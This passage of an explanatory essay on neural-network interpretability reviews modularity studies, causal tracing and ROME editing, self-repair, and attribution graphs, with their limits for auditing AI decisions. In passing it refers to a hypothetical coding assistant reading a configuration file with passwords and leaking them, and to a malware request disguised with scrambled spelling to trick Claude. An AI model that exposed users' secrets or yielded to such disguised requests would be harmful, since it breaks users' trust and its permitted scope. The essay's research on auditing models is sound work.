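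Superposition also leaves misleading connections in the weights. In the pentagon, the first feature raises the reading of the second by 0.31, even though the two may be unrelated. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, not just why it produced one output.

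### Clusters in the weights

Some early attempts to find modules looked only at the weights. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which the units are points and the size of each weight is the strength of a link. They then asked whether an algorithm could divide the units into groups with strong links inside and weak links between, much as Simon's building divides into rooms. Their score for a division into groups X₁ to Xₖ is the *normalised cut*:

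n-cut = Σᵢ (strength of links leaving Xᵢ) / (total strength of links at units in Xᵢ)

A low score means that the links between groups are weak relative to the groups' total link strength. In Simon's building, each room has a total link strength of 2.02, of which 0.02 comes from links leaving the room, so dividing the building into its two rooms gives a score of about 0.02. If the walls between rooms conducted heat as well as the partitions inside them, the score would be 1.

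Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups. They compared the score with that of networks whose weights they had shuffled within each layer, because a few very large weights can make any graph look clustered. The results varied with the design and the training method:

- Networks with simple, fully connected layers had learned to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. They were often more clustered than all 50 shuffled versions, especially if the researchers had switched off random units during training (*dropout*) or removed 90 per cent of the weights (*pruning*).
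- Mid-sized image networks trained on small photographs were usually no more clustered than their shuffled versions, except with certain kinds of dropout combined with pruning.
- All six of the larger image networks, which other researchers had trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, were more clustered than nearly all of their 100 shuffled versions.

In another test, each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. Processing the two halves separately before combining them would help with this task. Networks trained on it were more clustered, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks trained on pairs of identical digits, which suggests that the clusters are related to what the network computes. But the effect is modest. An earlier version of the research, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes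 the trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

A more basic limitation is that the method groups units. Suppose two inputs, a and b, each pass through the two-unit layer to their own output. If each function has its own unit, the graph falls into two unconnected pieces and the score is 0. If the functions lie along the diagonals, the outputs are the same, but every input and output has a link of strength 0.71 to both units. The best division into two groups now scores 1, as bad as the building whose walls don't insulate. A poor score can therefore mean that a network has no modules, or that its modules don't line up with its units. Even from a good score, an auditor can't learn what a group does.

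### Masks over single weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) chose a function that a trained network could perform, such as adding, and looked for the weights it needed. They froze the network's weights and trained a *mask*, a list of which weights to keep, with a penalty for each one kept. The remaining weights were enough for adding, and the researchers could test what else the reduced network could do. They could also invert the mask to delete only those weights and see which abilities the network lost.

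This approach can succeed where clustering fails. In the example with inputs a and b, function A uses the four weights that connect the units to input a and output a, and function B uses the other four. The functions share both units but no weights. Csordás and colleagues make the same point when they describe units as mere "wires" for transmitting information. The advantage disappears once another layer processes the mixed units. To triple A's output and leave B's unchanged, that layer would need the weights 2, 1, 1 and 2, each of which contributes to both functions.

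Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks use different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when they need one function twice. To test for reuse, they trained networks to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d. The networks learned to add using mostly separate weights for each sum, whereas a programmer would write one adding routine and call it twice. In the simple feedforward network, deleting the weights for the first sum cut its accuracy from 100 to 20 per cent and left the second sum at 94 per cent. Deleting the weights for the second sum left it at 21 per cent and the first at 92. In a recurrent network, which works through its input in steps and carries activations from one step to the next, the damage was confined even more closely to the sum whose weights were deleted.

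When the networks had to add or multiply the same two numbers, they also separated the operations to some extent, mainly in the middle layers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. With only the weights for addition, the feedforward network tended to add even when the instruction was to multiply. The recurrent network tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests that it had separated the operations less.

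Image classifiers had weights that only one class depended on. Without the weights exclusive to aeroplanes, a network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Its accuracy on most other classes stayed about the same.

Duplicated modules can mislead an auditor. If a network has learned the same rule in two places, she might find and correct a faulty copy, confirm that the fault has gone, and miss the copy that the network uses in other circumstances. Csordás and colleagues found signs of such duplication in language tasks too. They gave networks commands such as "jump twice" to translate into sequences of moves. The networks relied on particular weights for particular combinations of words, even when one rule covered all the combinations.

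### Looking for better axes

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for modules in subspaces of the activations. If h is the vector of activations in a layer, they look for a matrix Q that rewrites it as

z = Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

where z_A should serve one function, z_B another, and z_res holds everything else. How modular a network looks depends on what Q may do. For *unit-level* modularity, Q may only reorder the units. For *orthogonal* modularity, it may rotate the whole space, as in the example with the diagonals. For *linear* modularity, it may also stretch and slant the space, within a limit, so the subspaces need not be at right angles.

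The extra freedom matters when a network stores its functions along directions that aren't at right angles to each other. Suppose increasing A by 1 adds 1 to the first unit, while increasing B by 1 adds 0.6 to the first unit and 0.8 to the second. With A = 3 and B = 1, the units hold 3.6 and 0.8. An intervention that changes only A or only B has to move the activations along that function's direction. A rotation keeps its axes at right angles, so it can't line up with both directions. A general linear map can, by computing A as h₁ − 0.75h₂ and B as 1.25h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the two units.

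Saha and colleagues first tested recurrent networks with 256 units each. They trained Q together with two simple linear readouts, until z_A alone was enough to give the right answers for task A and z_B was enough for task B. For the test, they set z_A or z_B to zero at every time step, converted the result back into ordinary activations, and let the network carry on. They summarised the damage in a *double dissociation index*:

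DDI = max( min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0 )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the losses of accuracy on the tasks the researchers meant to disrupt, and c₁ and c₂ are the losses on the tasks they meant to spare. The index is positive only if the smaller intended loss exceeds the larger unintended loss.

One set of networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which to report. With a linear map, the average accuracies were as follows:

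| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else (z_res) | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The smaller intended loss is 31.4 points and the larger side effect is 3.6 points, so these averages give an index of about 0.28. This is a strong result because guessing gets half the answers right, and a network reduced to guessing loses only about 37 points. The last row shows that the separation is incomplete, since both tasks also depend on activity outside the two subspaces, and damage there lowers accuracy on both equally.

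The other networks learned 11 tasks at once. Saha and colleagues compared two of these tasks that have little in common, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some of these networks used the softplus activation function, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1.

| Networks | Units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
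| Softplus, 11 tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, 11 tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion or colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, so a crude assignment of units to tasks worked. In the tanh networks that learned 11 tasks, only 30 per cent of units varied mainly with one task, and removing them damaged performance on other tasks so much that the index was zero. A search for a better assignment raised it only to 0.08. Earlier researchers had concluded from such units that tanh networks lack modular structure. The higher scores for rotations and linear maps are good evidence against that conclusion.

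With softplus, the best linear map found scored 0.70, while the best rotation found scored 0.73. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the true best linear map should score at least as high as any rotation. The search evidently doesn't always find the best map, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Could the search create what it finds?

These scores would be meaningless if the map were flexible enough to match anything, as happened with the non-linear alignments that Sutter and colleagues fitted to random networks. Linear maps are much less flexible, but a linear map of 256 units still has more than 65,000 adjustable numbers, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls.

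For the motion and colour networks, they generated 100 random maps per network that stretched the space exactly as much as the fitted map but in random directions. The average index for these maps was 0.0009. They also trained new maps on shuffled correct answers, which gave an index of 0.010, compared with 0.261 for the real answers in the same experiment. No random or shuffled map had an index as high as the real one for its network.

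The method also did not cleanly separate functions that should be inseparable. In the 11-task networks, some pairs of tasks share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli at once and comparing them after a delay. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for these pairs never rose above about 0.05. Saha and colleagues then tried to make a vision model separate the exact shape of a handwritten digit from the digit it represents. Anyone who knows the exact shape also knows the digit, so a clean separation would have revealed a flaw in the method, but they did not find one.

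These controls make it unlikely that the linear map created the separation. However, the researchers chose their maps in a way that favoured dissociation more directly than the training objective alone would suggest. During training, they repeatedly estimated how much each version of the map would damage the targeted tasks, and they kept the version with the best estimate. They calculated the final scores on new trials, which limits this problem. A high score also doesn't mean the map is unique, since a different division of the activations might pass the same test.

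The motion and colour networks also carry some information that they barely use. A standard method finds the single direction along which activity best predicts the motion signal. Activity along this direction accounted for 77 per cent of the signal's variation, but removing the direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The index levelled off only when the subspaces had about 15 to 20 dimensions each.

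### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues tested their larger models with *retrieval*, in which they took an image or a sentence and looked for its nearest neighbours within each subspace. This is a weaker test than removing subspaces and measuring the effect on behaviour, which they did not do for these models.

For images, they trained the map to separate content (what a picture shows) from style (how it looks), by placing pictures with the same content close together in one subspace and pictures with the same style close together in the other. They tested it on a different set of images, made by redrawing 100 photographs in the same 100 artistic styles, so that each image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. In a vision transformer called Swin-Base, images of the same style were 16 times as common among neighbours in the style subspace as in the content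 subspace. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and 1.1 with a reordering of units, where 1 means no separation. Most other network designs gave similar results. The main exception was the ResNet family, in which even a linear map barely separated style from content.

For language, they tried to separate grammar from meaning. Each test sentence came with paraphrases and sentences that used the same grammatical pattern but were about a different topic. The scores below measure how much better the right subspace was than the wrong one at finding the correct match on the first try, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no advantage.

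| Model | Units: grammar, meaning | Rotation: grammar, meaning | Linear map: grammar, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17, 0.04 | 0.95, 0.56 | 0.98, 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.94, 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.48 | 0.95, 0.79 |

The largest of these, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters and dates from 2019, so the table provides little evidence about the models behind current agents. Paraphrases also share many words, which makes matching by meaning easier than it looks. The controls with random labels and overlapping functions used a vision model, and the language models had no equivalent controls.

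Retrieval shows that a model's activations contain separable information about grammar and meaning, but not that the model uses the two separately. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing the content subspace to see whether a model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures. Until somebody does this, the evidence for separable functions is much stronger for small recurrent networks than for language models.

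### One component for each answer

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a formal criterion for when a classifier divides into parts. They make one component for each class by keeping only some of the original network's units. To classify an input, they run all the components and choose the class whose component gives it the highest score. The network counts as decomposable if three conditions hold:

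1. On inputs near a decision boundary, the combined components disagree with the original network at most 10 per cent of the time.
2. For any two components, the number of units they share is at most half the number that either of them uses.
3. Each component leaves out at least 30 per cent of the units.

Lee and colleagues concentrate on inputs near the decision boundary because a crude copy of a network can match it on easy inputs but differ on close decisions. They use the 20 per cent of inputs for which the network's two highest scores are closest together.

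The paper reports results for masks trained on three small models, in four combinations of model and task. A small version of the language model BERT passed when it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, with 5 per cent disagreement and a maximum overlap of 0.36. The same model failed when it sorted news stories into four topics, with 21 per cent disagreement. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, failed on photographs because their components disagreed too often with the original. The abstract claims that language transformers "largely preserve semantic boundaries under decomposition", but one pass and one failure by a single small model are weak evidence for that.

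Comparison with other methods shows why the criterion has more than one condition. When Lee and colleagues removed weights with a standard compression method called Wanda, the components disagreed with the original only 1 per cent of the time, less often than the masks that passed. But their overlap was 0.99, so the method had produced 14 nearly identical copies of one network.

Even in the successful case, the components were hardly more separate than random selections would have been. Each component kept half of the units. Two random halves of a network have an overlap of about one third, because they share a quarter of all units and together cover three quarters. The maximum overlap between components was close to that, at 0.36. With 14 components, the average unit belongs to seven of them. The result shows that a different half of the network is *sufficient* for recognising each category.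 It doesn't show that any unit is dedicated to one category, because Lee and colleagues didn't test whether removing the units for one category leaves recognition of the others intact.

Their masks also keep or delete whole units, so they can't find modules that lie along other directions. Lee and colleagues plausibly attribute the failures in image classifiers to representations that many classes share. These failures don't conflict with Saha and colleagues' finding that content and style can be separated in similar models, because Lee and colleagues tried to separate classes instead and didn't try a rotation.

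### Specialised units and experts

Some units in trained networks correspond to one recognisable thing, but *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that this seems rare in large language models. The language results of Saha and colleagues also suggest this, since the unit-level scores for GPT-2 XL were zero. However, they tested only the broad distinction between grammar and meaning, so their test could easily miss a highly specialised unit, such as one that responded only to closing brackets in computer code.

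*Mixture-of-experts* models seem a better place to look for modules, because they have some by design. In such a model, several smaller networks, called experts, replace each layer's feed-forward network. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. An auditor can record which experts processed which token. Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as chemistry or French. Training sets the router's weights along with all the others, and developers usually add a penalty to make the router spread tokens fairly evenly among the experts.

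The router's record of which tokens it sends to each expert can easily mislead the auditor about what an expert does. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 tokens are computer code, and one expert receives 90 of them. If it receives 250 tokens altogether, only 36 per cent of the tokens it receives are code, and it may be doing something that code and other text both need, such as keeping track of punctuation. To justify calling it the code expert, the auditor would need a double dissociation between this expert and another. She would also have to check where the router sends a disabled expert's tokens, since another expert might take over.

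Lee and colleagues note that architectures with separate experts encourage specialisation but don't provide a criterion for when the resulting parts are a valid decomposition of the model. An auditor can divide the network cleanly at the boundaries between experts, but each expert is still a neural network with its own mixed units and may contain several functions along different directions.

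## Experiments that try to locate a decision by intervening on a network

Measuring a network's structure can reveal separable parts, but an auditor also wants to know which parts produced a particular output. To find out, a researcher can change something inside the network, rerun it and see whether the output changes. Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well because a researcher can read every activation, alter any of them and repeat the run exactly. Even perfect access may not be enough, according to two warnings that predate current language models.

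### Changing one thing at a time

Thórisson warned Muehlhauser that changing one thing at a time in a tightly coupled system is "a race with combinatorics". A language model with 32 layers has 64 large components, if each layer's attention heads count as one and its feed-forward network as another. Ablating them one at a time takes 64 experiments, ablating every pair takes another 2,016, and ablating every possible combination would take about 18 billion billion.

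Single ablations are not enough to locate a decision, because they can miss parts that compensate for each other. Thórisson also warned that a system of this kind may behave like an entirely different system without one of its major functions. A researcher who ablated such a function would then be studying the damaged system instead of the one that made the decision.

This argument rules out an exhaustive search, but a researcher with a good hypothesis needs to test only the combinations that the hypothesis makes predictions about. The size of the problem also depends on how tightly a network's parts are coupled, which researchers can measure.

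In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer, and ran three video games on it. They then removed the processor's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining removals stopped only one game.

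If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the results form a double dissociation. But Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions such as adding, and one game may need a function that another doesn't. For instance, a transistor that carries a one into the highest digit of a sum affects only games that add large numbers.

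The processor has modules, including registers that hold data and a unit that does arithmetic. The experiment failed to reveal them because every game uses many of them at once. Jonas and Kording thought removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. Researchers who study language models can come closer to this by writing two prompts that differ in only one fact.

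### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, *causal tracing*, uses three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. *Clean run.* The model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
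2. *Corrupted run.* They add random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. *Restored run.* They keep the noise but put back the clean vector at one token and one layer, then let the model finish.

The effect of that vector is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 90 to 1 per cent and restoring one vector raises it to 41 per cent, the effect is 40 percentage points.

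Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring the vector at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the feed-forward networks' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention's. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt.

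To test this, they edited the weights of one feed-forward network. Their editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W as a store in which a vector k for the subject retrieves a vector Wk for what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they take the subject's vector k\* and search for a vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". They then replace W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

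C summarises how the vectors for different subjects vary. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other vector k, the edit changes the output by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is close to zero if the subjects of k and k\* have little in common. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time after an edit.

That success is weaker evidence than it looks that causal tracing had found the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and compared the tracing effect at each layer with how well an edit worked there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of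 the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

Edits succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time on average at every layer tested except the last. This is probably because all the layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong enough signal for "Paris" at one layer can outweigh a signal for "Seattle" from another. An auditor who stops a leak by editing layer 6 therefore hasn't shown that layer 6 caused it.

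Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task closer to causal tracing, in which the edit has to make the model give the correct answer despite the noise. Here the tracing results did help predict which edits would work, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

It is also unclear whether ROME edits what we would ordinarily call a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that edits perform much worse on tests of symmetry and synonymy than on the original wording. For example, a model edited to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" may not name Canada when asked which country has Rome as its capital. In the averages of Meng and colleagues, feed-forward networks are important early and attention is important late, but many individual facts do not show this pattern.

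### When another layer takes over

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant, because later layers may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is what a layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The *total effect* is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output for a different prompt and let the later layers respond.

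One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer may also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In most layers it was smaller. The following made-up numbers show how this can happen:

| Contribution to the answer's score | Intact network | Attention layer A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layer A | +10 | 0 |
| Later attention layer B | +1 | +5 |
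| Late feed-forward networks | −4 | −1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 |

Layer A contributed 10 points, but removing it lowers the score by only 3, because the later layers restore the other 7. McGrath and colleagues found a similar proportion, about 70 per cent, in the middle layers of the real model. In one of their examples, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The rest of the recovery comes from late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer. They lower it less when the attention layer that promoted that answer is removed, so this part of the recovery involves no backup.

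This is the problem of backups that Stich raised against Clark's test. Layer B could have supplied the answer, but in the intact network layer A supplied most of it. An auditor explaining what happened should name layer A, but to prevent it from happening again she has to deal with layer B too.

Measuring the direct effect avoids the distortion because it excludes how later layers would respond to a removal. But it misses parts that affect the answer mainly through other parts. Early layers in this model had almost no direct effect on the answer, although removing them had a large total effect. An auditor would need both measurements and a record of which later layers changed after the removal.

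The model that McGrath and colleagues studied repaired itself even though its developers hadn't switched off random units during training, so that practice can't be the full explanation for self-repair, which some researchers had suspected it caused. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would make backups useful.

When McGrath and colleagues removed a layer, the attention layers other than the one that compensated barely changed their contributions, and they describe the layers as relatively loosely coupled. If other models and tasks are similar, researchers may have to test far fewer combinations than Thórisson's argument suggests. However, the experiments covered only factual prompts and entire layers, and the smaller parts within a layer may be more tightly coupled.

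### Building a graph of the steps

Causal tracing and ablation can identify an important layer, but they don't show what it computes or how later layers use the result. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs*, which aim to show the intermediate steps between a prompt and an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

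Because single units often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It consists of features, most of which are inactive on any given token. People name a feature by looking at examples of text that activate it. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output at that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the features there have activations

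aₗ = f(Eₗxₗ)

where Eₗ is a matrix of learned weights and f sets small values to zero. The substitute then approximates the output of the feed-forward network at layer l as

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

where each D holds the weights from the features of one layer to the output of another. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the original outputs while using few features at a time.

When the largest transcoder replaced the original networks in an 18-layer test model, the model predicted the same next token on just half of the prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy cases did not raise the figure. Because of this mismatch, when they explain the model's output on a particular prompt, they add *error terms*, which make up the difference between the original and the substitute at each token and layer.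 They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one.

The error terms guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, so this agreement is not evidence that the explanation is right.

With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 2 and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 to that feature. The graph shows each active feature as a node and each contribution as an arrow. The researchers then remove the nodes that matter least, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so people group related features by hand to make the graph readable.

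### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

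The graph contained two routes from Dallas to Austin. On the longer route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital. The two branches combined to promote "Austin". The other route connected Dallas to Austin directly.

The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activations in Claude itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital almost unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but had little effect on the Texas features. This part of the computation therefore shows a double dissociation, although nobody designed it as two parts.

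The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles the transplants used to test causal abstraction. It is good evidence that Claude used an intermediate step for the state, because replacing the state features changed the answer to the new state's capital. Replacements that were not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, so the step seems to be partly specialised for states.

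An auditor could reasonably say that the Texas features are where the model identified the state, but would find it harder to say where it decided on "Austin", because the direct route from Dallas also contributed to that answer. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A decision can also be located in time. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word.

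Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". When the researchers added features for "green" and suppressed those for the two original candidates, the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. In another test, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" to 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

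Other research looks for early signs of a decision without tracing the features involved. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong and colleagues trained *probes* (simple classifiers) on language models' activations at the end of a prompt. The probes could predict properties of a response before the model had written any of it, including its length and the model's eventual answer to a multiple-choice question. This result suggests when the information became available, but it doesn't identify the components that produced the information or will use it. A decision may therefore have a fairly definite time even if nobody knows where in the network it happened.

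An action may also be predictable before the model has chosen it. Suppose the coding assistant from the password case reads the whole configuration file in nine sessions out of ten. A probe that ignores the activations and always predicts a full read will be right 90 per cent of the time. Even a probe that does better may only be detecting something that makes a full read likely, such as the file's name, before the network has used that information to choose.

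To determine more reliably when the decision was made, a researcher could change the activations at the moment in question and check whether the action changes. She could then leave those activations alone and introduce a new reason against the action at a later step, such as a warning that the file contains passwords. If changing the activations alters the action but the warning does not, the assistant had probably decided by that moment. If the warning does alter the action, the earlier state was closer to an inclination.

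The experiments with poems cover the first half of this test but not the second. It will also be harder to tell when an agent made a decision than when a model chose a rhyme. An agent's decision can develop over dozens of steps, and Jin and colleagues found that the step that caused a failure may barely stand out in the activations.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and warn that even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

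Some of the missing steps are inside the error terms. An error term contributes to later features but has no inputs of its own, so an investigator can't trace an output back past one. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders are probably worst at reconstructing unusual text like this, and auditors who investigate attempts to trick a model will see a lot of it.

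Copying the attention patterns hides other steps. Asked in a multiple-choice question for the year the Second World War ended, Claude correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step determined where attention went, which the method copies without explaining. The researchers later found features that become active on the correct option, but they had to look for them separately.

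Graphs also normally show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why Claude invents a fact about somebody, an investigator has to find out why those features were inactive. In the password case, the assistant might also have had a feature for withholding secrets that something in the project's instructions suppressed. That feature wouldn't appear in the graph unless the auditor already suspected it and added it.

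In these explanations, an arrow between neighbouring layers is more reliable than a chain of arrows that runs through most of the model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the substitute and original models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles). The differences grew considerably over further layers.

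For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues caution against relying on their method for safety audits. It may reveal a dangerous mechanism, but they say failing to find one would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### The method by late 2026

Attribution graphs have spread beyond the company that introduced them. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions of the work by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode. A free software library, *circuit-tracer*, builds graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users change features to test what they find. Outside investigators can therefore repeat such experiments on open models, but the experiments require a model's weights, which companies usually keep private for their most capable systems.

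A feature found at one layer may not survive to the next. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, the contributions of neighbouring layers tended to oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. At that similarity, the second of two equally large contributions cancels about a fifth of the first. If layers simply built on each other's results, their contributions should point in similar or unrelated directions.

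Self-repair appears when a researcher removes part of a network, but this correction happens in ordinary runs. The correction also seems to be learned. It was absent in one model after 5 per cent of its training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution caused a matching change in how strongly the next layer counteracted it.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the layers after them remove the unsuitable ones. This is an interpretation, and the two other model families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, did not show the effect. If the interpretation is correct, an auditor who finds a feature for "read the whole file" in layer 12 may have found a candidate that layer 13 mostly removed. She would have to check that the feature persisted, or that something used it before it disappeared.

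The same process might explain why researchers often have to amplify features far beyond their normal levels to change a model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues made Claude give a synonym instead of an antonym, but they had to raise the synonym features to six times their normal activation. If later layers partly cancel a feature that doesn't suit the context, a weaker change may not affect the output. An intervention this strong shows what the network can be made to do, which may differ from what it ordinarily does.

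Patrawala and colleagues argue that this gives transcoders, especially those that span several layers, an advantage over tools that describe the residual stream one layer at a time. A cross-layer feature can represent the net result of a proposal and its correction. But a graph of net results doesn't show the proposal being rejected, which may be what an auditor wants to see. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a similar loss with a prompt about Copenhagen. A graph built from single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, while the cross-layer version merged these steps and hid the interaction.

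### Whether mechanisms are worth looking for

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of research on the internal mechanisms of networks have produced few useful results, and that the goal is mistaken. They doubt that anyone could compress the workings of a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists don't explain storms by following individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer researchers to start with large patterns of activation, such as those that represent honesty, and use them to monitor and control models.

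Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind agree with part of this. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they describe moving away from the goal of reverse-engineering entire networks, though they still study what happens inside models. They choose a practical problem, try the simplest method that might help, and judge progress by performance on a measurable task. They consider a partial explanation worth having if it helps solve the problem.

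Neither side expects complete explanations soon, so they disagree more about whether small mechanisms are worth the effort of finding. On Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, because both involve complex mechanisms that emerge without anyone intentionally programming them. A biologist can learn how a drug blocks an enzyme without being able to predict everything the cell will do. Whether researchers can do the same with a network depends on how many of its mechanisms they can understand separately.

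The steps Claude takes from Dallas to Austin show that some single answers can be explained. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression doesn't count against such explanations, because a single answer may depend on only a few of a model's features. Their complaint about usefulness is harder to answer. An auditor has to investigate the incident that occurred and can't choose prompts for which the method works, as a researcher can. If the method fails on three prompts out of four, it will often fail on the prompt the auditor needs to explain.

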